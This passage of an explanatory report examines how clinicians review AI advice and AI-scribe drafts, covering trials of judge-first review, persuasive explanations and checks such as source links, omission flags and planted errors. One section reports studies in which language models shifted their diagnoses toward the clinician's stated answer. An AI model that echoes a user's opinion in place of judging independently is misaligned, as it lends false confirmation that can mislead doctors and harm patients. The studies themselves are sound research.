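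The case for deferring to the AI is convincing if only average accuracy matters, but a missed cancer harms a patient far more than an unnecessary test does. Doctors also rarely know how accurate the AI is for patients like the one they are diagnosing. If reviewers routinely defer, their signatures no longer provide the independent check that regulators expect.

### Explanations that persuade

One proposed safeguard is for the AI to explain its advice, so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. In an early test, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that recommendations from a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to the summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. They also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis,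 even though the explanations contained errors.

Citations had a similar effect in the dermatology experiment. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they saw some. Perceived support also raised the share of the AI's right answers that they adopted from 34% to 76.9%.

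The groups were small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously. If so, the citations had a smaller effect than the figures indicate.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

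| Format of the AI's output | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

GPT-4 helped radiologists most when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and they followed its errors no more often than when it gave only a diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning, in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although this also removed cases where the AI's help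 could have made the most difference.

The result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors use differential diagnoses partly to avoid settling on one answer too soon. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone, and the wrong answers came from only a few cases. Still, a list of alternatives isn't enough to stop radiologists from choosing the top one.

### A recommendation is easier to see than framing

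The assessment in a clinical note can also rank diagnoses, but the doctor reviewing it doesn't have to give a separate answer. The pathologists knew that the number on the screen was the AI's, and they had to enter their own. A doctor who reviews an AI scribe's draft accepts its framing by leaving the text unchanged.

Researchers can also mark a recommendation, such as an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, as right or wrong. They can't do this for the order of the facts in a patient's history, because there is no correct order. Clinicians could therefore resist every wrong recommendation in a trial and still sign notes that give the wrong impression.

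A figure like 7% therefore can't be applied directly to AI scribes, whose effect could be larger or smaller. Doctors may resist a scribe's framing less because it is harder to notice than a wrong suggestion. But a scribe mostly repeats what the doctor said during the visit, so it gives the doctor less reason to change their mind than a diagnostic AI, which offers a new opinion.

### Radiologists who edit AI drafts

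Radiology reports are more like AI-drafted notes, because the radiologist edits and signs a text. They differ in that the report is itself the diagnosis, and the radiologist has the scan open while editing.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a small pilot by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), comes closest to a planted-error test of drafted notes. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a standard template and sometimes from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports and added one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding, to half of the drafts. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

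Reports that began as AI drafts had an average of 0.27 such errors, and those that began as templates had 0.38. That is about eight errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts.

The radiologists must have removed many of the planted errors. The design suggests that about 15 of the 30 AI drafts had at least one, and no more than about eight significant errors remained. This looks better than the result for patient messages, where physicians missed two thirds of the errors. Having the scan in view may explain some of the difference, but some planted errors may have been too minor to count as significant.

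The comparison group also started from a draft, a template that described a normal chest with phrases such as "no pleural effusion". For an abnormal scan, the template contained false statements. The pilot therefore compared two kinds of draft, and the AI's was often more accurate. With only three readers, the pilot could not rule out a moderate increase in errors. Four of its authors worked for a radiology AI company.

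Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, made a larger comparison with real patients. For each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft of the chest X-ray report and another wrote a report independently. Experts scored the edited reports 4.36 for quality on average, compared with 4.12 for the independent ones, and the edited reports took 18.3% less time. A senior radiologist revised both before the hospital issued a final report. Bai and colleagues did not check whether errors in the AI drafts remained in the edited reports, so the edited reports could be better on average and still contain some of the AI's mistakes.

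Radiologists may also check drafts differently as they get used to them. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. The share of AI reports they accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, suggest that these changes reflect growing confidence in the AI. A rising acceptance rate, like a low edit rate, can't show whether that confidence was justified.

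## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's version

A doctor who signs an AI draft unchanged leaves no record of what they would have written alone. Judge-first review would create that record by having the reviewer record a judgment before opening the AI's draft or opinion and deciding what to keep. Medical educators call a step like this a cognitive forcing strategy, because it makes people reason at a point where they could otherwise skip it.

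Two studies published in 2026 used the procedure, one with physicians and one with medical students. Neither found a clear benefit.

### How an early entry could help

Suppose the doctor seeing the woman with burning chest tightness has to type a one-line judgment before the scribe's draft will open. The doctor writes, "Possible angina, reflux second. Tight on stairs, father's heart attack at 50." The draft then opens, and its assessment is "Reflux."

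The doctor now has a record that the draft could not have affected. The physicians who looked for omissions in the UC Davis pilot had no such record. Because the father's heart attack is on the screen, the doctor can easily see that the draft omits it.

The entry also shows when the doctor and the draft disagree. A doctor who reads only the draft may sense that "Reflux" is a bit too definite and let it go. When the entry and the draft give different leading diagnoses, the doctor has to choose between them. Software could flag the mismatch, and a hospital could count how often the signed diagnosis followed the draft instead of the entry, which an edit rate doesn't measure.

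Finally, the entry can make the doctor produce a differential diagnosis, but only if the form requires a second possibility. With a blank box, the doctor could write just "reflux" without considering anything else.

All of this assumes the doctor thought of angina. If the doctor said "reflux" during the visit and then typed it, the scribe's draft would probably match. The match would look like confirmation from a second source, although both versions came from the same remark.

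### Doctor first or AI first

In a randomised trial, *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues at Stanford directly tested whether it matters if doctors record their judgment before or after seeing the AI's. The trial was open to licensed physicians in internal, family or emergency medicine, according to its registry record (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Diagnostic Reasoning With Customized GPT-4 Model*). Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, reports that the analysis covered 70 physicians (39 residents and 31 senior doctors), nearly all in internal medicine.

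The physicians worked through written cases. For each one they had to give three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely, and propose the next diagnostic steps. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in marked the answers. The two groups used a customised version of GPT-4 in a different order:

| Step | AI as first opinion | AI as second opinion |
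|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physician goes straight to the AI | Physician uses any resource except a language model, such as Google or PubMed |
| 2 | AI analyses the case | Physician records an answer |
| 3 | Physician responds with their own view | AI gives its analysis |
| 4 | AI sets out where the two agree and disagree, criticises both views and invites discussion | Same |
| 5 | Physician gives a final answer | Physician may revise the first answer |

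The main analysis covered 254 completed cases, 108 with the AI first and 146 with the physician first. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 75% on average, compared with 82% for those who used the AI as a second opinion and 85% for those who used it as a first opinion. The AI alone scored higher than both groups that used it, with 87% in Cohen's account and 90% in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026).

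The overall difference between seeing the AI's opinion before answering and seeing it afterward could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Those who answered first still gained 14.9 points on these parts compared with conventional resources alone.

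This result is evidence against judge-first review, but only for average accuracy in this trial. The AI scored at least 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so any procedure that kept doctors independent of it was likely to lower their scores. Judge-first review is meant to protect against wrong drafts, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the researchers planted wrong answers.

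After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These changes are the closest available measure of harm. Physicians in the other group had no earlier answer to compare with, so it is unknown whether the AI misled them more often.

The researchers also called their results exploratory. In 10% of second-opinion cases, the software failed to display its comparison of the two views, which was meant to make disagreement visible.

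### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The AI's own output moved towards the physicians' views when they answered first, although its instructions told it to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases that the researchers analysed afterwards, the AI included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

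*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, ran models on the same case with and without a clinician's answer to separate copying from ordinary agreement. In simulations using the trial's data and GPT-4o, the AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list in 8.3% of runs without the clinician's answer and 79.4% of runs with it.

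They then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Giving the models an expert's answer raised the share of AI lists containing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the expert's answer already contained it. An answer that left out the correct diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models, so current ones may echo the expert's answer less.

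An AI that only repeats a doctor's opinion is worse than no AI. A doctor who writes "reflux" and then receives a fluent analysis favouring reflux will feel more confident, although the AI has added nothing. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise clinicians who use highly agreeable models to get the AI's view before giving their own. They also found that adding a statement of doubt to the clinician's input, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", largely restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tried.

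Asking the AI first is compatible with judge-first review if the doctor writes the judgment where the AI can't read it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests a similar approach, as a hypothesis to test, in which the clinician and the model each record a preliminary judgment before anyone shares a candidate diagnosis.

Sealing a doctor's judgment before they see the AI's draft works less well with an ambient scribe, because the draft is based on audio that includes the doctor thinking aloud. It can still keep the draft from influencing that judgment, but the draft is not an independent opinion.

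### First answers that stuck

A doctor who commits to an answer may also stick to it. Bentegeac and colleagues had 97 physicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnose difficult kidney cases. In the AI group, physicians entered up to three diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their list. In 178 responses, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Physicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong.

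Only one of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 apparently include cases where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone, so this figure may understate the risk. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also answered first, but they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows how much answering first helped.

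Some physicians in the kidney trial may also have made perfunctory entries. Those in the AI group included the correct diagnosis in 25.4% of their first answers, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, even though physicians were randomly assigned and the groups had similar backgrounds. The physicians who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into the first answer, though the difference could also be due to chance. If their entries were perfunctory, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% after the suggestion exaggerates the AI's benefit. It is fairer to compare the 57.5% with the 37.2% in the group without AI.

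The same problem could affect the Stanford trial. Its registry record lists only two groups, so the 75% figure for conventional resources probably comes from the first answers of physicians who were about to get the AI.

Clinicians may move towards the AI's version even after answering carefully on their own. The Boston oncologists and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study all answered alone first, and their later versions still moved towards the AI's. Recording an answer first is unlikely to help much unless the reviewer has to look at it again.

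Some designers try to protect judgment by making the AI's advice less directive, without changing when doctors see it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physicians had to decide on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice:

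| What physicians saw | Decisions that experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians did not perform significantly better or worse with any of the advice formats than with no advice. But they did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, even though always following the recommendation would have made only 31.8% of their decisions optimal. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a better treatment close to it. Whether the recommendation was good or bad, they also chose the exact treatment it named more often than unaided physicians did.

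Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that doctors can think more about the patient when they are given a plain recommendation than when they have to consider a list of options. The study shows that leaving doctors more room to reason doesn't reliably improve their decisions, though it didn't test having them record a judgment before seeing the AI's version. Doctors may even find a definite draft easier to argue with than a vague one.

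### Students who wrote their notes first

The other 2026 study more closely resembles reviewing a scribe's draft. Talwalkar (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical*, describes an experiment at Yale in May 2025. All 104 first-year medical students took a practical examination in which they interviewed and examined people playing patients. Each student then had 48 hours to write a note on one encounter without seeing any AI text.

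Meanwhile, a commercial scribe generated its own note from the recording. After submitting their notes, 47 students volunteered to receive the AI note and write a second version, using as much or as little of the AI note as they liked. Eight trained fourth-year students scored the notes with QNOTE, a checklist covering ten parts of a note, and rated each item unacceptable (0), partly acceptable (50) or fully acceptable (100). The same rater scored both of a student's notes without being told they were a pair.

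| Part of the note | Average for student's own note | Average after seeing the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint (why the patient came) | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| History of the present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Plan | 81.9 | 76.6 |

The only notable change was in the chief complaint. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes included in that section. After students saw the AI notes, their fully acceptable chief complaints fell from 21 to 16 and their unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Some students had apparently shortened a correct sentence to match an incomplete one, which would mean the AI note influenced them even though they had already written their own. But with ten comparisons, one result at p = 0.05 could easily occur by chance.

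Talwalkar concludes that clinical reasoning did not suffer, since scores stayed similar on the parts that require relevant findings and a prioritised list of problems. Talwalkar also cautions that the study's workflow may explain this result, because students had to form their own judgment before they saw the AI's version. In ordinary practice, clinicians start with the AI's note as the first draft.

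That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because no group started from the AI note. The scores may also have stayed the same because students changed very little. The study also had no group that revised its notes without AI. Nine of the ten averages fell slightly in the second version. Most of those drops could be chance, but they make "no detriment" less certain than it sounds.

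The checklist mainly measures whether a note is complete and orderly, so a student who replaced a sensible leading diagnosis with the scribe's might have kept the same score. The students were also writing without patients waiting. Of these students, 55.3% noticed that the AI note left out important details, but a doctor who has never written a separate note has less to compare the AI note with.

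The weakest students may have gained. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest scores improved, while eight of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. Talwalkar warns that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average when people are measured again.

### One line before the draft opens

Few doctors would write a whole note before reading the draft, since the scribe is meant to save them that work. It would be more practical to have them write one line after the recording stops, giving the leading diagnosis, one alternative and the most important finding. That line would stay visible beside the draft's assessment until they sign the note.

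The 12-word entry for the woman with chest tightness takes 18 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, or perhaps 30 with some thought. A fuller entry, like the one in the Stanford trial, would take longer. Cases in that trial took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but a later analysis of physicians who had followed the procedure found a significant difference of 92 seconds.

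Mass General Brigham reports a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Scribe use was associated with 13 fewer minutes a day in the EHR and 16 fewer minutes of documentation, so users seem to have spent a little more time elsewhere in the record. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits had twice the reduction in EHR time. If that means twice the average, they saved about 26 minutes a day.

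Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, and that an average user turns the scribe on for eight of them and a frequent user for 16. Both numbers are guesses. The daily cost of judge-first review would then be:

| Time per entry | Average user (8 visits) | Frequent user (16 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds (one line) | 4 min | 8 min |
| 57 seconds | 8 min | 15 min |
| 92 seconds | 12 min | 25 min |
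| *EHR time saved by the scribe* | *13 min* | *about 26 min* |

One line would use up just under a third of the saving, and a full differential nearly all of it. The estimate for a full differential is probably too high for routine visits, because the trial's cases were difficult and the physicians had not met the patients. Doctors could also paste the line into the assessment, which they often rewrite anyway. They could skip the entry at visits with nothing to diagnose, such as a repeat check of stable blood pressure.

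Doctors may still resent the time it takes to fill in the box. If they do, they will likely write entries such as "as discussed" or "see note", which take three seconds and offer no protection. A hospital could check a sample of entries for an actual diagnosis, but that would take other staff time.

Drafted replies to patients' messages may be a better place to start, since doctors can see them before forming a view and the drafts for cancer patients sometimes misjudged urgency. Before the draft appears, the doctor could record with one click whether the patient needs to be seen today, this week or not at all. If the doctor chose "today" and the draft recommends rest and fluids, the software could flag the conflict before the doctor sends the reply.

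### Not yet tried on real notes

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested recording a judgment first among practising clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes about their own patients. The Stanford trial tested practising physicians on written cases, with no note to sign. The Yale study used scribe notes, but the note writers were students and the patients were actors. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, published in October 2026, still describes its "reasoning-first" pathway for training doctors as conceptual and not experimentally validated.

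Trials in real clinics are possible. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial in which an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions and notes, with no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. The trial tested whether the tool helps, not when clinicians should see its output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed research on clinicians working with AI and asked for more trials within real workflows. They could combine only three studies on time taken, which showed no overall difference but could not rule out a change of more than four minutes either way.

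Talwalkar calls for randomised trials that compare AI-first and human-first workflows. For AI scribes, researchers could ask every doctor to write a one-line assessment and randomly assign them to do it before or after seeing the draft. Both groups would do the same amount of typing. If the assessments written after seeing the draft matched it more often, the difference would measure the draft's influence. Comparing the two groups' signed notes would show whether writing the assessment first had protected the final record from that influence.

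## Tools and rules for checking a draft against its source

Judge-first review takes place before the reviewer opens the draft. Safeguards used afterwards show where a sentence came from, mark text that looks doubtful, or check whether reviewers catch mistakes. Hospitals could have tried several of these on copied text long before they had AI scribes.

### What became of the safeguards for copied text

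In February 2016, the working group behind Tsou and colleagues' review recommended that record systems make copied text easy to identify and show where it came from, and that hospitals train staff to copy safely and monitor how they copy. If the record system had done both, the emergency doctor who read "PE" could have seen that the entry was copied and opened the original note.

Few systems could mark copied text at the time. Several organisations told the group that doing so had slowed their software, and the group warned that users might turn the feature off. Different fonts and colours could also clutter a note assembled from many sources. *Preventing copy-and-paste errors in EHRs* (2015), a bulletin from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, covers the same hazards but carries a disclaimer that it is "not a standard".

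At least one major supplier, Epic, has built software that sorts every character in a note into one of 12 categories by origin. Grattan and colleagues used it to highlight the copied text in the intensive care notes they checked. Copied text in that unit still grew from 42% of the text in residents' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the software was recording it. In 2023, clinicians at the same institution told Corby that they wanted a tool to identify copied text automatically and name its author. They also used Epic, so they may not have known it could highlight copied text, or may have wanted the highlighting to appear without having to ask for it.

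It is still unclear whether marking works, because neither study compared readers who saw the markings with readers who did not. Grattan and colleagues cite evidence that banning copying reduced hospital readmissions, but add that bans have not lasted.

Marking text by origin would probably help less with an AI scribe. Most of a typical signed section at UC Irvine seems to have come from the draft, so most of it would be highlighted. The next reader would still not know which of the software-written sentences need checking.

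### What official guidance asks reviewers to check

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) advises clinicians who use ambient scribes to review the summary for accuracy and quality, ideally as soon as the consultation ends. They should look for hallucinations, missing information, over-summarisation and bias related to the patient's characteristics. It also advises them to label records that AI helped to create, keep notes on what the scribe does well and badly, and report near misses, and it warns them about automation bias.

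The advice on timing is sensible because the clinician's memory is the only source for anything nobody said aloud. "Over-summarisation" is the item on the list closest to framing, but the list does not include whether the note puts the right problem first.

*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 analysis of official documents, found that guidance on AI scribes is most consistent in calling for verification but defines it differently. One Australian document requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the record. A doctor who confirmed every sentence in a draft could reasonably claim to have validated its content without having shown that the draft was complete.

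The Texas law and the 2026 letter from the MHRA and NHS England also rely on the clinician's review, but whether the clinician can find a fact that the draft left out depends on the tools the hospital provides.

### Links from each sentence to the recording

A source link connects a sentence in the draft to the part of the recording or transcript that supports it. In the invented case of the woman with chest tightness, links would work like this:

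| AI draft | What the doctor finds in the transcript | What the doctor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Burning chest discomfort after meals" | The woman describing it | The sentence is true |
| "No symptoms on exertion" | The woman mentioning the stairs | The sentence is false |
| "Reflux" | The doctor saying that it "could be reflux" | The draft has dropped the doubt |
| Nothing about her father | No sentence, so no link to open | Nothing |

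A doctor who opens the links can catch the false sentence and the missing "could be", but not the omission. The links also don't help the doctor notice the framing, because a mention of the father in the draft's last line would be linked just as well as the opening words about meals.

Checking every link can confirm that the conversation supports each statement in the draft, but not that the draft includes the right statements or presents them in a sensible order. If a visit produces ten relevant facts and the draft includes six, there are 210 possible selections, or 151,200 drafts if the order counts. All of them would pass the check, including one that opens with meals and leaves out the father.

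In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues tested AI summaries of patients' earlier notes, each with a list of the source notes at the bottom. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the health record, and for others they also had a summary. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it, and took 9.45 minutes per patient with it and 10.30 minutes without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

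Physicians who had the summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, without going back to the original notes. They said they valued the references but disliked having to scroll to the bottom for them, and one suggestion was to show the source when the cursor passes over a sentence. Because every summary came with references, the study can't show whether they helped anyone catch a mistake. A direct test would plant errors in drafts and show the references to only a random half of the reviewers.

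Links also work only if the source still exists. The Victorian Department of Health's *Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), an advisory for the Australian state's public health services, recommends discarding the scribe's by-products as soon as practicable, on the grounds that nobody needs them once the clinician has signed. If those by-products include the recording and transcript, discarding them protects patients' privacy, but a colleague who doubts the word "Reflux" a month later can't check it against what the woman said.

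### Flags for doubtful and missing facts

Few doctors will open 30 links per note, so some developers want software to pick out the sentences worth checking. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (2026) proposes running several speech-recognition models and directing a person to the passages where the transcripts differ. This could catch a misheard drug name, but not a false sentence that the scribe wrote from a correct transcript.

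*CARE* (2026) describes a small test of flags for hallucinations and omissions. Three clinicians, all co-authors, read source texts and AI summaries, highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out, and edited the summaries. They removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences with the flags and 47% without them.

The result for omissions looks better, with a measure called assisted coverage rising from 50.4% to 79.0%. If an omission counts as covered once the software has flagged it, part of that gain would appear even if the clinicians ignored every flag. But all three clinicians highlighted more true omissions themselves when they had the tool. The researchers did not have clinicians score the final summaries, and they call the results preliminary.

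Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of AI checker by having them score 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. On a measure of how well the checkers told the two notes apart, where 0.50 is chance, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem.

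The software did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of those without one. If 18 of every 100 drafts have an omission, as physicians reported at UC Davis, this method would flag about 12 of the 100, seven of them correctly, and miss the omission in 11 others. A doctor who assumed that unflagged drafts were safe might read those 11 less carefully than before. These rates come from test notes, and the researchers found that their settings did not transfer directly to notes from commercial scribes.

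People may also accept flags too readily, a possibility that Fox and colleagues could not rule out in their audit of commercial scribes.

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes software that compares the transcript with the draft and prompts the clinician for the one missing fact that would most improve the note. If the draft is adequate, no prompt appears. A prompt about heart disease in the family would make the doctor supply the father's history. But the software's instructions rank prompts by how much more complete they would make the note, so it could request the dose of an antacid and leave the assessment as "Reflux".

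### A blank assessment and plan

A hospital could let the scribe draft the history, examination and results but leave the assessment and plan for the clinician to write. This is meant to limit the draft's influence on framing and on decisions about care, because the clinician has to choose which diagnosis to put first and how certain to sound. It would not remove false statements from the history or add information the scribe left out.

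The evidence for having clinicians write the assessment themselves is indirect. Some clinicians at UC Irvine inserted only the drafted sections they considered reliable, but the researchers did not compare these clinicians' assessments with those of colleagues who edited a drafted one. Clinicians there edited the assessment and plan most heavily, which suggests that writing that section themselves would add less work than writing the others.

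However, a doctor who reads the drafted history before typing the assessment may still absorb its framing. A history that opens with meals suggests reflux even if the word never appears. Leaving the assessment box empty may also lead doctors to copy text into it. In the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues reviewed, every assessment and plan contained copied text, and 46% contained text by another author. After a long clinic, a doctor might paste in the assessment from the last visit, which would replace the AI's framing with an older one.

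A blank section also deprives the doctor of good suggestions. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, raters preferred AI drafts edited by eye surgeons to answers the surgeons wrote from scratch. A trial could randomly assign clinicians to scribes with or without a drafted assessment, then have independent doctors judge the diagnoses and plans against the recordings.

### A second reader who starts from the recording

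A second reader would listen to the recording or read the transcript without seeing the draft, write down the main facts and the likeliest diagnosis, and only then open the signed note. Of these checks, only this one could catch false statements, omissions and framing. A reader who had written "tight on the stairs, father's heart attack at 50" would notice the mismatch if the note opened with meals and concluded "Reflux". If the reader caught this soon enough, the doctor could still order heart tests.

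The closest measured support for this comes from fact-listing software, which automates it. In ten notes, one of the fact-listing methods and the best ordinary checker disagreed about whether anything was missing. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team judged the notes blind and agreed with the fact-listing method on all ten. But that method flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions.

A human reader might find more, but would not know what the doctor saw during the examination. Readers also disagree about what matters. The Boston oncologists who answered the same messages on their own included largely different content. Two AI models grading the importance of the same facts agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.18). Agreement reached 0.66 in a later comparison that used written criteria. A hospital would need such criteria before treating a difference in emphasis as an error.

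A clinician's own note can't serve as the reference standard either. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes from two public research collections against their transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. Some notes turned a tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a firm diagnosis, so human writers also make uncertain statements sound certain.

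Reading every note a second time would use up the time that the scribe saves, so checking a sample is more realistic. Checking one in 20 of the 7,545 notes in the UC Davis pilot would take about 63 hours over two months if each check took ten minutes, which is a guess. A hospital could learn from this how often its notes mislead, but the checks would directly protect only the patients whose notes were sampled.

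### Planted errors and alerts for unedited notes

Hospitals could also routinely test reviewers with planted errors. The software would occasionally insert a known mistake into a draft, record whether the clinician corrected it, and remove it before the note entered the record. This would measure how often reviewers miss false statements and omissions. It would not work for framing, which often has no single correct version.

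Biro and colleagues did not test whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful, though it might if complacency is part of the problem.

Results for individual doctors would come slowly. A doctor who uses the scribe for 16 visits a day and gets one planted error per 100 drafts would need 125 working days to see 20 of them. If the doctor missed seven, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 18% to 57%, so the method suits departments better than individuals. Planting errors is also risky, because a doctor might act on one before signing the note. A false allergy could change a prescription within a minute, so the safest errors to plant are those that are least important to catch.

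Alerts based on how much physicians edit their drafts would be cheaper. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) recommends that practices track how many notes go out unedited and treat a physician who stops editing as a warning sign. Bala, who analyses billing and workflow for medical practices, does not report testing the idea.

An alert of this kind would often be wrong. Physicians at UC Davis had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. A careful doctor who handled 16 notes a day and edited only the remaining 32% would, by chance, leave ten in a row unedited about twice a month. The alert would also miss a careless doctor who changed one word in each note. Even real edits are weak evidence of checking, as the ketoacidosis draft in Biro's experiment showed.

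An alert that a doctor's edit rate has fallen well below its usual level would make more sense as a reason to investigate. The hospital could send a few of that doctor's notes to a second reader to find out whether the drafts had improved or the doctor had stopped reading them.

### Does responsibility make reviewers more careful?

The official guidance makes the clinician who signs a note responsible for it. One objection is that this settles who is to blame for a bad note but doesn't help anyone notice that it is bad. For example, a doctor who has forgotten the father's heart attack won't remember it just because they are liable for the note.

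Clinical responsibility may still lead some doctors to check AI drafts thoroughly. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content, but they saved no time because they checked everything. The researchers attribute this to a clinical responsibility that physicians can't delegate. The pilot was small, however, and did not measure how many errors the physicians missed.

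The history of copied notes supports the objection. Professional guidance already made authors responsible for verifying whatever they copied, yet in one survey cited by Tsou and colleagues, 83% of 143 dermatology residents reported copying an earlier author's account of a patient's history without confirming it. Corby's interviewees also copied despite knowing the risks. This doesn't show that personal responsibility had no effect, since checking might have been even rarer without it.

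Holding doctors responsible for mistakes in a draft probably helps most with errors they can find by reading more carefully, such as a drug the patient doesn't take. It should help less with omissions and framing, because even a careful reader needs the recording or an independent judgment to catch them. Researchers could test this by adding false statements to drafts, deleting facts from them, and telling a random half of the reviewers that they will have to account for any mistakes they miss.

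Making only the signer responsible gives hospitals and software companies less reason to pay for better checks. Individual doctors usually can't add source links to an AI scribe or lengthen their appointments. Under the Victorian Department of Health's advisory, the clinician who signs "retains all responsibility" for the note's accuracy and completeness. But the health service and the vendor agree on how long to keep the material the clinician would need to check it.
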